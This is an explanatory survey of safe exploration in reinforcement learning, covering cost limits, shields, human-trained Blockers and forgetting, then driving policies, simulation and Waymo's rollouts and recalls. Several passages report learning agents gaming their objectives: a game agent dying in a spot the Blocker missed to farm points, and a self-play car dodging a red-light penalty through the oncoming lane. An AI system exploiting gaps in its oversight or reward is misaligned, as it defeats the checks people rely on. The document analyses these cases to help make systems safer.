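A performance floor based on a baseline strategy also works less well when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the floor to contextual bandits, where the baseline can be a company's existing strategy and one decision doesn't affect the situations that follow. But a robot that has driven into a ditch gains nothing by returning to its usual way of driving. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the baseline may not immediately rebuild the reserve of reward that allows exploration, and that no learning algorithm can guarantee that it will do at least as well as the baseline at every moment.

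### Limits on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps harm separate from reward. The designer decides which events count as a cost, such as collisions, and sets a limit $d$. The system then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total cost}] \le d$$

A common way to enforce the limit is a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, which acts as a price on harm. The system maximizes

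$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total reward}] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total cost}] - d\right)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ as it learns. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a trip by a fast route and 8 by a slow one. The fast route leads to a collision on 10% of trips and the slow route never does. The designer allows 0.02 collisions per trip. With a penalty of $\lambda$ points per collision, a fast trip is worth $10 - 0.1\lambda$ on average, so the robot takes the fast route until the penalty reaches 20. Above 20 it switches to the slow route, collisions stop, and the penalty starts to fall. The penalty eventually hovers around 20, with the robot taking the fast route on about one trip in five.

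The robot now meets the limit exactly, averaging 0.02 collisions per trip. But each fast trip still has a 10% chance of a collision, five times the average the designer allowed, so a limit on the average does not protect people on the fast route.

The robot also broke the limit while it was learning. When the penalty started at zero and rose by 0.4 per trip, the robot took the fast route on its first 50 trips. The expected number of collisions on those trips was five, and the limit allows one. The designer had specified that collisions are bad, but the robot still had to learn which route causes them.

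*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard way to formulate safe exploration. It also introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated control tasks for comparing methods. At the time, developers trained mostly in simulators, but the researchers expected more training to move into the real world, where mistakes matter more.

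### Safe training and a safe result

A system can do a lot of damage while learning a safe policy. The difference between the risks it takes during learning and those its final policy takes is largest in *off-policy* learning, where the system may collect data with one policy while improving another. The exploring policy can take risks that the finished one avoids.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, March 2026) presents COX-Q, a method that tries to keep cost, its measure of harm, within a limit while it explores. COX-Q starts with the action the current policy prefers and shifts it towards actions that might earn more reward. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, it picks a direction for the shift that should not raise the cost or lower the reward. It also restricts the size of the shift. For example, if the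 limit is 5, the predicted cost is 4 and each unit of shift adds 0.5, it shifts the action by at most two units.

The researchers compared COX-Q with four earlier methods in three simulated traffic scenarios: overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction. Each method trained for 512,000 steps in each scenario, then drove 2,000 test runs. The totals in the table cover all three scenarios and exclude the first 5,120 steps of each training run. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road.

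| Method | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 6,000 test runs | Test runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 918 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 288 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| TQC-ORAC | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

TQC-ORAC's finished policy looks almost as safe as COX-Q's, but TQC-ORAC had more than twice as many unsafe events in training. CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training in all three scenarios, but its finished policy had nearly twice as many as COX-Q's. By a simple calculation, COX-Q's safer finished policy would offset its 624 extra unsafe events in training, compared with CAL, after about 33,000 trips. That calculation treats all unsafe events as equal and ignores who suffers them.

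Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario because training was slow, so the small difference between CAL and COX-Q in training could be chance. The evidence is stronger that COX-Q greatly reduces the harm done by TQC-ORAC's kind of exploration. Even so, thousands of crashes would be intolerable on a real road. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't control harm effectively until it can predict harm reliably, which it often can't early in training. In separate navigation tasks with few accidents to learn from, the system at first underestimated the danger and exceeded the safety limit.

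*SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a single measure, the number of times a simulated robot falls before it first reaches a given level of performance. This prevents a method from looking safe in training merely because it never learned the task.

### Expanding from a safe start

Engineers who tune a drone's controller must avoid settings that make it crash. Standard optimization methods often test settings far from the original because those are the most informative, so they may try unstable ones early on. According to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), SafeOpt, a method proposed in 2015, is designed to avoid any failures during the search. It begins with one setting that the engineers know is safe and gradually expands the search from there.

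Designers give the system one setting known to be safe and the assumption that similar settings give similar results. Suppose the known setting scores 10, anything below 4 is unsafe, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of adjustment. Every setting within three units of the known one must then be safe. If the system tries a setting three units away and it scores 8, the safe range extends another two units beyond that setting.

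Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, adapted SafeOpt to a real four-rotor drone. Their version fits a statistical model that gives each setting $a$ an estimated performance $\mu(a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(a)$. A setting counts as safe if

$$\mu(a) - 2\sigma(a) \ge J_{\min}$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable performance. Among the safe settings, the system considers those that might be the best and those that might, after a good result, allow it to classify more settings as safe. It tries the most uncertain of these, updates the model and repeats. The drone's performance improved without a failure during the experiments.

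This limit applies to every trial rather than to the average, but only with high probability. If the model is right, a setting exactly at the boundary still has about a 2% chance of being unsafe, and such risks add up over many trials. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, all policies tried in $T$ updates stay within their limits with probability at least $1 - T\delta$. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, $\delta$ has to be one in 100,000.

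A system that starts without a safe policy has to search for one, and the policies it tries during the search may break the safety limits. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a method that begins with such a search. It proves that, with high probability, every policy the method tries afterwards is safe. For the search itself, it only bounds the total violation.

### Keeping a way back

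Much of the theory of exploration assumes that a system can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Mathematicians call this property *ergodicity*. The assumption fails when a helicopter can crash or a skier can end up at the bottom of a valley with no lift.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore require the system to keep a way home. If exploration stops at an arbitrary time $T$ in state $S_T$, the requirement is

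$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{return home from } S_T)\right] \ge \delta$$

where the average covers both where exploration might lead and what the surroundings might be like. With $\delta = 0.9$, the system needs a 90% chance of getting back. It must also have one return plan that works well across all the possible surroundings. Suppose a canyon has two exits, one of them is a dead end, and a rover can try only one. A way out certainly exists, but the rover's chance of taking it is only 50%.

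Finding out whether any policy meets this requirement can take an impractical amount of computation, so the researchers use a stricter condition that is easier to check. This makes the system more cautious than the original requirement would. In one small test, a move with a 20% risk of getting stuck counted as having a 40% risk.

They also simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars over 15,000 steps. The outside knowledge was a rough height map from orbit and the rover's slope limits. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could become trapped by going down a slope it couldn't climb back up.

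| Required chance of getting back | Uncertainty about the terrain removed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Safety made exploration more productive here, as it often will when a mistake ends the experiment. Among the rovers with a requirement, the one with the strictest learned the least, and a requirement of 100% made exploration impossible. The study gives only one result for each level, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

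Ensuring that the rover can always return home protects the rover but not bystanders. A delivery robot that can always return to its depot could still hit someone on the way.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

Some dangers are simple enough to describe in advance. For example, developers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, whatever its learned policy recommends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this idea by building a filter, called a *shield*, from a precise safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can behave.

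One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to one litre a second flows out. The valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The learning system looks for the most energy-efficient way to run the tank. The shield prevents it from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow with no outflow could fill the tank.

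Software finds such limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It identifies every state from which the system can stay safe forever, even if the environment always behaves in the worst way the model allows. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of those states. For the tank, the software built the shield in less than a second.

A shield can either give the learning system a list of safe actions to choose from or let the system choose freely and replace only unsafe choices. With the second method, the operator has to record which action actually ran, as a news site has to when an editor overrides its software.

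In simulations of a car driving around a block, the shielded system never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing when the experiment ended. The shield's guarantee is stronger than a limit on average harm because it covers every action from the first. But it holds only if the model is right. If water could actually flow in at three litres a second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed. Amodei and colleagues also doubt that designers can list every possible failure for something as complex as a power grid.

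### A human who blocks unsafe actions

When nobody can write the rule down, a person can watch the system and stop it. Saunders and colleagues tested this in three Atari video games, treating certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a second program, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the rest of training.

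Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy level. After 16 million frames with an earlier Blocker, it found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen, which the Blocker didn't recognize as dangerous. Exploration led the agent to this gap, and the extra points made it return. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

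The method's main limitation is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. That was possible only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. With an agent that already avoided most of them, $\rho$ would be about 100,000 and the job would take 110 days of watching around the clock. For a harder game, in which dangers appear only after long exploration, the researchers estimate at least a year.

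A system can save labour by asking a human mentor for help only when it is unsure. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a system must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the system can ask less and less often while its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, shrinks towards zero. These results describe very long runs. They also assume that the mentor can answer in time, which rules out many fast-moving tasks.

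### When caution does harm

Excess caution can prevent a system from finding safer behaviour. Suppose a hospital's usual procedure injures 2% of patients and a new one would injure only 1%. If the hospital's software may not try the new procedure until its own data show that the procedure is at least as safe, it never will, because it can get those data only from trials. The safety rule therefore causes lock-in to the more harmful procedure. Over 10,000 patients, this results in 100 extra injuries, and nothing in the records links them to the rule.

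SafeOpt can get stuck in a similar way. *BOATS* (2024), which applies such methods to controlling unstable combustion, notes that SafeOpt may never reach a better safe region if unsafe settings lie between that region and the starting point. In the March 2026 driving study, TQC-ORAC's finished policy ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 overtaking runs. It had about as many collisions in those 2,000 runs as COX-Q, so its extra hesitation made it almost no safer.

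A system can explore with less caution when the conditions of a trial make the worst outcome recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice pilot keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if it is switched off. Amodei and colleagues suggest flying an experimental drone high enough for another controller to rescue it, so that it can try almost anything.

### Forgetting rare dangers

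A system can also lose safe behaviour it has already learned. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this happens with neural networks. Once a system avoids accidents, they become a tiny share of its training data. Further training on ordinary situations changes the whole network, including its predictions about dangerous ones. Eventually the system may rate a dangerous action highly again, and it has to have another accident to relearn to avoid it. A system that stores a separate value for each situation in a table doesn't have this problem, but such tables are impractical for complex tasks.

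In a simple pole-balancing game, a standard neural-network learner typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, and its failure rate levelled off above zero. Saunders and colleagues found the same pattern in Pong, even with a penalty larger than any score the agent could earn. They then tested whether random exploration was the cause. The table shows how often the agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was still stopping these attempts.

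| | Random choices | No random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Learning continues | 0.012 per episode | 0.079 per episode |
| Learning stopped | 0.003 per episode | 0 |

Stopping the learning helped, but removing the randomness while learning continued did not, which is good evidence that forgetting was the main cause. An operator who turns off exploration to make a system safer may therefore leave it exposed to forgetting for as long as it keeps retraining.

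Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to predict the chance of an accident within the next few steps. The learner subtracts a penalty proportional to this chance from the value of each move, so it avoids states that come just before an accident. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, even when accidents have become rare. Its training labels come from a detector, such as a car's impact sensor, that registers an accident only after it has happened. The method can therefore prevent repeats but not the first accident.

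In the pole-balancing game, some versions with intrinsic fear failed only a few hundred times. In the more complex Atari game Seaquest, the method raised the score, but the system lost lives at about the same rate. Both studies of forgetting used small networks and video games, so they don't show how quickly a large modern system would forget.

Freezing the policy prevents forgetting, but the system then can't adapt when conditions change. If learning has to continue, the filter or Blocker should stay on permanently. Operators can also check its log for a rise in blocked actions, which can reveal forgetting before anyone gets hurt.

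## Driving: exploring without endangering people on the road

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if it acts at random 1% of the time, it takes 360 random actions an hour. Most of them would do no harm, because at 50 km/h the car travels only 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, and the next decision can correct any odd steering. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) puts the US average for human drivers at about 800,000 km per police-reported crash. At 40 km/h, driving that distance takes 20,000 hours, during which the car would take 7.2 million random actions. But if just one of those caused a crash, the car would crash as often from exploration alone as people do from all causes.

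The car would also learn little from them. To find out whether it can merge into a smaller gap, it has to continue the manoeuvre for perhaps three seconds, or 30 decisions in a row. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of being random, 30 consecutive random ones will never happen in practice. Useful exploration in driving therefore needs longer and more deliberate deviations from normal behaviour, which are more dangerous. In the simulated traffic tests described earlier, every method had thousands of collisions and road departures while learning, even though the methods were designed to limit harm.

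### The distance needed to check a change

Suppose a company has a new policy and wants to show that it crashes no more often than people do. If the policy crashed at exactly the human rate, the probability of driving $n$ kilometres without a crash would be

$$P(\text{no crash}) = e^{-n/800{,}000}$$

This probability falls to 5% when $n/800{,}000 = \ln 20 \approx 3$, which makes $n$ about 2.4 million km. A policy with a worse crash rate would be even less likely to drive that far without a crash. So if the new policy drives 2.4 million km without a crash, the company can say with 95% confidence that the policy's crash rate is no higher than the human one. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below $3/n$.

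A good policy can easily fail this test. One exactly as safe as a human driver passes only 5% of the time, one twice as safe passes 22%, and one ten times as safe passes 74%. A single crash raises the required distance to 3.8 million km, and a second raises it to 5 million. Strictly speaking, each new version of the software has to repeat the whole test.

The answer also depends heavily on the benchmark. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a figure of one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco, which would cut the required distance to about 74,000 km. City traffic is harder, but that figure comes from a study of ride-hail drivers and may include minor crashes that are never reported to the police. A company that compares its police-reported crashes with a benchmark that includes unreported ones will look much safer than it is.

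### Learning with a safety driver

The first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized car took place at low speed on an empty road, which avoided most of the danger. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, on 250 metres of private road. The system received images from one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and set the steering and a target speed. Its reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. A trial also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h.

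The car explored by adding random noise to its chosen actions. Each noise value depended partly on the one before, so the car drifted for a while instead of jerking. Larger noise exposed the system to more situations but made the car harder for the safety driver to anticipate. The researchers therefore had to balance exploration against the driver's comfort.

The best version learned to drive the whole road without a takeover after 11 trials, which covered 195.5 metres and took 15 minutes. A random policy needed a takeover every 7 metres, and driving straight ahead needed one every 23 metres. These are the best results for each method, on one road without traffic. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the safety driver stopped the trial and the system discarded it. Kendall and colleagues also point out that takeovers become rarer as the car improves, so the reward gives it less and less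 to learn from.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further in *From Learning to Mastery*, training an unmanned ground vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among ordinary pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The vehicle used lidar (a laser scanner), cameras and radar, and made ten decisions a second, 100,000 in total. The researchers describe this as about two hours, although at that rate it would take nearly 2.8 hours.

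This system has no reward function. It learns what good driving is only from the human supervisor, who also takes over to prevent accidents. When the supervisor takes over, the system gives the supervisor's action a value of +1 and its own rejected action −1. It then spreads these values to similar situations, including those where nobody intervened.

At first the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the supervisor had to take over often. Takeovers became less frequent between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, then rose sharply around 50,000, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 60,000 steps they were falling again, and by 80,000 the vehicle could complete its route alone and handle several situations on a second route it had not trained on. The rise at 50,000 steps shows that the low takeover rate on quiet roads was a poor guide to how the vehicle would cope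 with people. The road tests provide individual examples but no measured crash rate, so they show that this kind of training is feasible but not that the result is safe.

Li and colleagues also compared their method in a simulator with reinforcement learning that had no supervisor.

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Test trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
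| PPO, no supervisor | 1,000,000 | 45,120 | 45 | 44% |
| SAC, no supervisor | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 7.9 | 73% |
| DSAC, no supervisor | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 7.4 | 77% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 50,000 | 32 | 0.6 | 83% |

Per step, supervision reduced collisions about twelvefold compared with the best unsupervised method. The difference in total collisions was more than 200-fold, but much of that was because the unsupervised methods trained for 20 times as many steps. The person was in control for about 30% of the supervised steps, and a person driving all 50,000 steps in the same simulator had 23 collisions.

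### Learning from takeovers on public roads

Robotaxi companies that still use safety drivers can also learn from the times those drivers take over, but takeovers are rare. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) cites a US average of 47,000 km per takeover, so a company would have to drive 4.7 million km to collect 100. The study covered 2,843 takeovers of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou, and the records were hard to use directly. The car may have made its mistake well before the driver reacted, and sometimes there was no mistake and the driver had just chosen to drive for a while.

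Their method searches each recording for the moment when another road user first did something unlike anything in the system's training history. If there is no such moment, the method discards the case. This filters out unnecessary takeovers, which could make the policy too cautious if it treated each one as a mistake. If there is one, the method recreates the scene in a simulator and varies what the other road user does, so that the policy doesn't just memorize one cyclist's path.

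When the driver takes over and brakes, we also can't find out whether the car would have braked in time, just as a lender can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Why copying people is not enough

A company could avoid exploring altogether by training its car to imitate human drivers, but people rarely get into danger, so the car would have few examples of how to recover from it. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) note in *TerraZero* that most recorded driving consists of lane following, gentle curves and routine stops. Recordings contain few aggressive cut-ins or near-collisions with pedestrians.

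Small errors can accumulate when a car learns to drive by copying people. If it makes ten decisions a second and copies people correctly 99.9% of the time, it makes a mistake about every 100 seconds. A mistake might leave it half a metre too close to the kerb, where people seldom drive. It has fewer examples to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, and eventually it can leave the road.

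In Li and colleagues' simulator, a policy trained only by imitating 50,000 steps of human driving completed none of its test trips. It had the fewest collisions per trip (0.12, compared with 0.31 for their own method), probably because it didn't get far.

More data helps, but slowly. The imitation model needs examples of what follows a mistake, and people can't safely provide them on a public road. A simulator is the obvious place to make these mistakes.

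### Self-play

In *self-play*, a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a self-play simulator built at Apple in which one neural network controls up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians at once. Each road user gets its own destination and reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights, and none can observe which kind the others are.

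The policy started with no driving skill and was trained without any examples of human driving. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, took under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors, and cost less than \$8,000 at the quoted rate of under \$5 per million km. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the simulated cars were still leaving their lanes and crashing. They all got through reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km, which is far more than any company could let real cars drive while they were still crashing.

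Most of this driving also soon became routine, so training skipped the examples in which the outcome was close to the system's prediction, up to 80% of the total. The remaining examples were the unusual situations that recordings of human driving lack.

The finished policy travelled over 3 million simulated km between incidents on average. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention a human figure of 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the comparison favors the policy because they reduced the simulator's random noise for this test and set every road user, each a copy of the policy, to put safety first. They also tested the policy in 44,097 short scenes from real roads, where it had 187 collisions. They judged that it could have avoided only five of these, since most of the others began with the vehicles already touching or happened because scripted traffic drove into it.

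This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to drive skilfully without endangering anyone. But as the researchers acknowledge, all of the work was done in simulation and largely left out perception, the task of working out where everything is from camera and sensor data.

### An attempt for a real city

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) describes what happened when researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried self-play for a car they eventually want to run in their own city. They trained on a detailed map with 436 km of lanes.

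Some skills emerged without a specific reward for them. In 128 scenarios where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once. In 63 attempts where two cars approached a junction on a collision course, they never collided.

Other behaviour would be unacceptable on a real street:

- In 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers examined, the car had avoided the penalty by going round the stop line through the oncoming lane. In the simulator, the line covered only the car's own lane.
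- At junctions, the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one of the 63 scenarios, so the policy was apparently ignoring them.
- The car stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When pedestrians were already walking across, it drove in front of them 15% of the time.
- In early versions, cars took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible in reality, until the researchers limited the tyres' grip.

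On a standard set of simulated routes, the Tartu policies scored about 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93. The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on far less driving, so more computing power may close part of the gap. But more training would not by itself stop a car from using the oncoming lane, because the reward made that a good choice. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red. They also assumed that the car could detect every object perfectly, which no real car can do.

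### How a policy exploits simulator errors

The oncoming-lane trick is an example of a more general problem. Suppose a simulator misjudges the risk of ten manoeuvres, making five look safer than they are and five more dangerous. A learning policy will tend to avoid the ones that look too dangerous, and may miss some useful options as a result. It will tend to favour the ones that look too safe because they seem to offer a higher reward, so it is most likely to exploit the errors that matter most for safety.

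Overestimates tend to correct themselves on a real road, as they did for the news site that overrated a headline, but not in a simulator. If the simulator overestimates the grip in a bend, the car can take the bend too fast a million times without sliding.

One remedy is to vary whatever the designers are unsure about. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car a random level of grip and slightly altered its response to steering and acceleration. They didn't reveal these values to the policy, so it had to find a way of driving that worked across the whole range. Policies trained without the varied responses made no meaningful progress in a different simulator. However, this method protects only against errors in quantities that somebody thought to vary.

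People are even harder to simulate accurately than tyres. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow moves pedestrians with the same equations as bicycles, whereas a real pedestrian can stop abruptly or step sideways. *SHRED* gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate rules of motion and separate rewards. Imitating recorded road users doesn't solve the problem. In Cornelisse and colleagues' 2025 study, the leading models of this kind collided in 5–6% of scenes, although the people in the recordings almost never did. When a car crashes in such a simulator, engineers first have to work out whether the car or the simulated traffic was at fault.

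### Learning to drive among people

Self-play has another weakness that would remain even if the simulated physics were perfect. Two copies of the Tartu policy can avoid collisions by both following the rule that the car on the main road gives way, but a human driver who meets one of them will expect the opposite. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

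Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that a small amount of human driving can reduce the problem. They first train an imitation model, $\tau$, on the human data and freeze it. Then they train the self-play policy, $\pi$, with a penalty for departing from it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{self-play loss} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

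Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' action probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new nine-second scenes, in which the other road users followed their recorded paths.

| Training | Human driving used | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
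| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

The combination did better than either method alone, and its collisions were less severe. Among the self-play policy's at-fault collisions, 23% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 2% for the version with human data. But with 30 minutes of human data, cars left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

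None of these policies is ready for the road, since an at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes works out to about one every 21 minutes of driving. The real rate might be lower because the recorded people couldn't brake or swerve in response, but Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how well their results transfer to real driving.

### How Waymo trains its cars

In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo describes a method that divides learning into two loops. In the inner loop, the driving policy learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a second model, the Critic, evaluates its behaviour. In the outer loop, the Critic searches records of real driving for poor decisions. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them, tests the result in simulation, and releases it only once its safety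 process finds no unreasonable risk. A separate system in the car checks each planned path before the car follows it, similar to the shields described earlier.

This is periodic retraining on live data, and the account mentions no trial manoeuvres on public roads. The company still explores in a broader sense, since it chooses which cities, roads and weather to drive in, and it enters new cities partly to learn from them.

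In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial camera and lidar data for scenes Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered. Examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The model builds on Genie 3, a general system from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos.

Engineers can also use the World Model to replay a real drive with a different decision. If a car gave way at a junction, they can simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead. This addresses a common form of lock-in, in which a car that always gives way never gets evidence that it could have gone safely. But the result depends on how the simulated driver of the other car behaves, and there is no real outcome to compare it with.

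### Do simulated rare events match reality?

Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* reports sharp disagreement about this approach. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, objects to companies using simulated data both to build their models and to validate them. She calls this "the ultimate in hubris" and predicts it will lead to deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says even the best simulators can't anticipate every hazard, and asks where the ground truth is when one AI system trains another.

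Raquel Urtasun, the founder of the self-driving company Waabi, replies by citing Waabi's reported realism score of 99.7%, which comes from comparing how its software drives in matching real and simulated situations. She agrees that companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles (204 million km) without a human driver, it had ten times fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had, and 13 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

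Waymo's record is good evidence that the whole system works well in the places and conditions where it operates, although the research is the company's own. The record is too short to settle the argument about rare events. If a hazard comes up once in 10 million km, Waymo's cars would have met it about 20 times over the distance the record covers. Even if they handled it correctly every time, the failure rate could still be up to about 15%, by the rule of three. They would probably never have met a hazard that comes up once in a billion km.

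Waabi's score has a similar limit, because a paired test needs a real drive to compare with the simulated one. Engineers can use the test to check the simulator's accuracy in ordinary traffic, and perhaps in hazards they can stage on a test track, but not in a tornado.

The two sides disagree less than the quotations suggest. Waymo writes that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars encounter when driving alone. The critics don't deny that simulation is useful for training, and Cummings's complaint is that companies do too little real testing to know whether their simulators are good enough. For rare events, she has the better argument. Simulated elephants are still worth including in training, since the car would usually train on no elephants otherwise, but handling them well in simulation should count for very little as evidence of safety.

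### Releasing a new version in stages

Because simulation can't provide the final proof, a careful company introduces a new policy gradually.

| Stage | Who controls the car | What the company can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody is on the road | Whether the policy fails in known situations | Errors in the simulator |
| Silent running | A person, while the software only records what it would do | Whether it detects objects correctly and where it disagrees with the driver | What its own choice would have led to |
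| Supervised driving | The software, with a person ready to take over | How real traffic responds to the car | Whether it would have crashed without the takeover |
| Limited area | The software alone, in a few cars on familiar roads | The real crash rate under those conditions | Performance elsewhere, and rare events |

Silent running is safe because the new software never moves the car, but this also limits what engineers can learn from it. If the software would have changed lanes and the driver didn't, the recording contains only what happened after the driver stayed in the lane. Inverse propensity weighting can't be used to estimate what would have happened after a lane change, because the driver didn't choose at random with known probabilities.

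Limiting the number of cars mainly protects against large mistakes. Suppose a new version crashes ten times as often as people do, or once every 80,000 km, and each car drives 300 km a day. A company that starts with 50 cars will have a crash about every five days, and should notice the problem within weeks. If it released the version to 3,000 cars at once, it would have about 11 crashes a day.

A small fleet is much worse at detecting a crash rate that is only slightly too high. If the new version crashes 20% more often than people do, it would take a fleet of 50 cars around ten years to detect this clearly. The company therefore has to watch for more common events, such as hard braking, takeovers and traffic violations, though it can't be sure how closely they track the crash rate.

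### Recent incidents

Two recent problems at Waymo involved situations that a simulator can easily include. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The following month, Wu and colleagues criticized Gigaflow for leaving out construction zones, which their own simulator generates automatically. If software misreads a closed ramp, every car running that version may repeat the mistake, which could endanger more people than one human driver's error would.

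The other problem is that Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin had driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025 and issued a formal recall in December. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA says most of the reported incidents happened after the fix (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

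The inquiry has not established that the fix failed. Waymo's cars have been driving more, which could have led to more reports, as could closer attention. It is also unclear whether the original fault came from learning or from a hand-written rule. But the case shows how hard it can be to confirm a correction to a rare behaviour, even for a company with a large simulator and a year of further driving.

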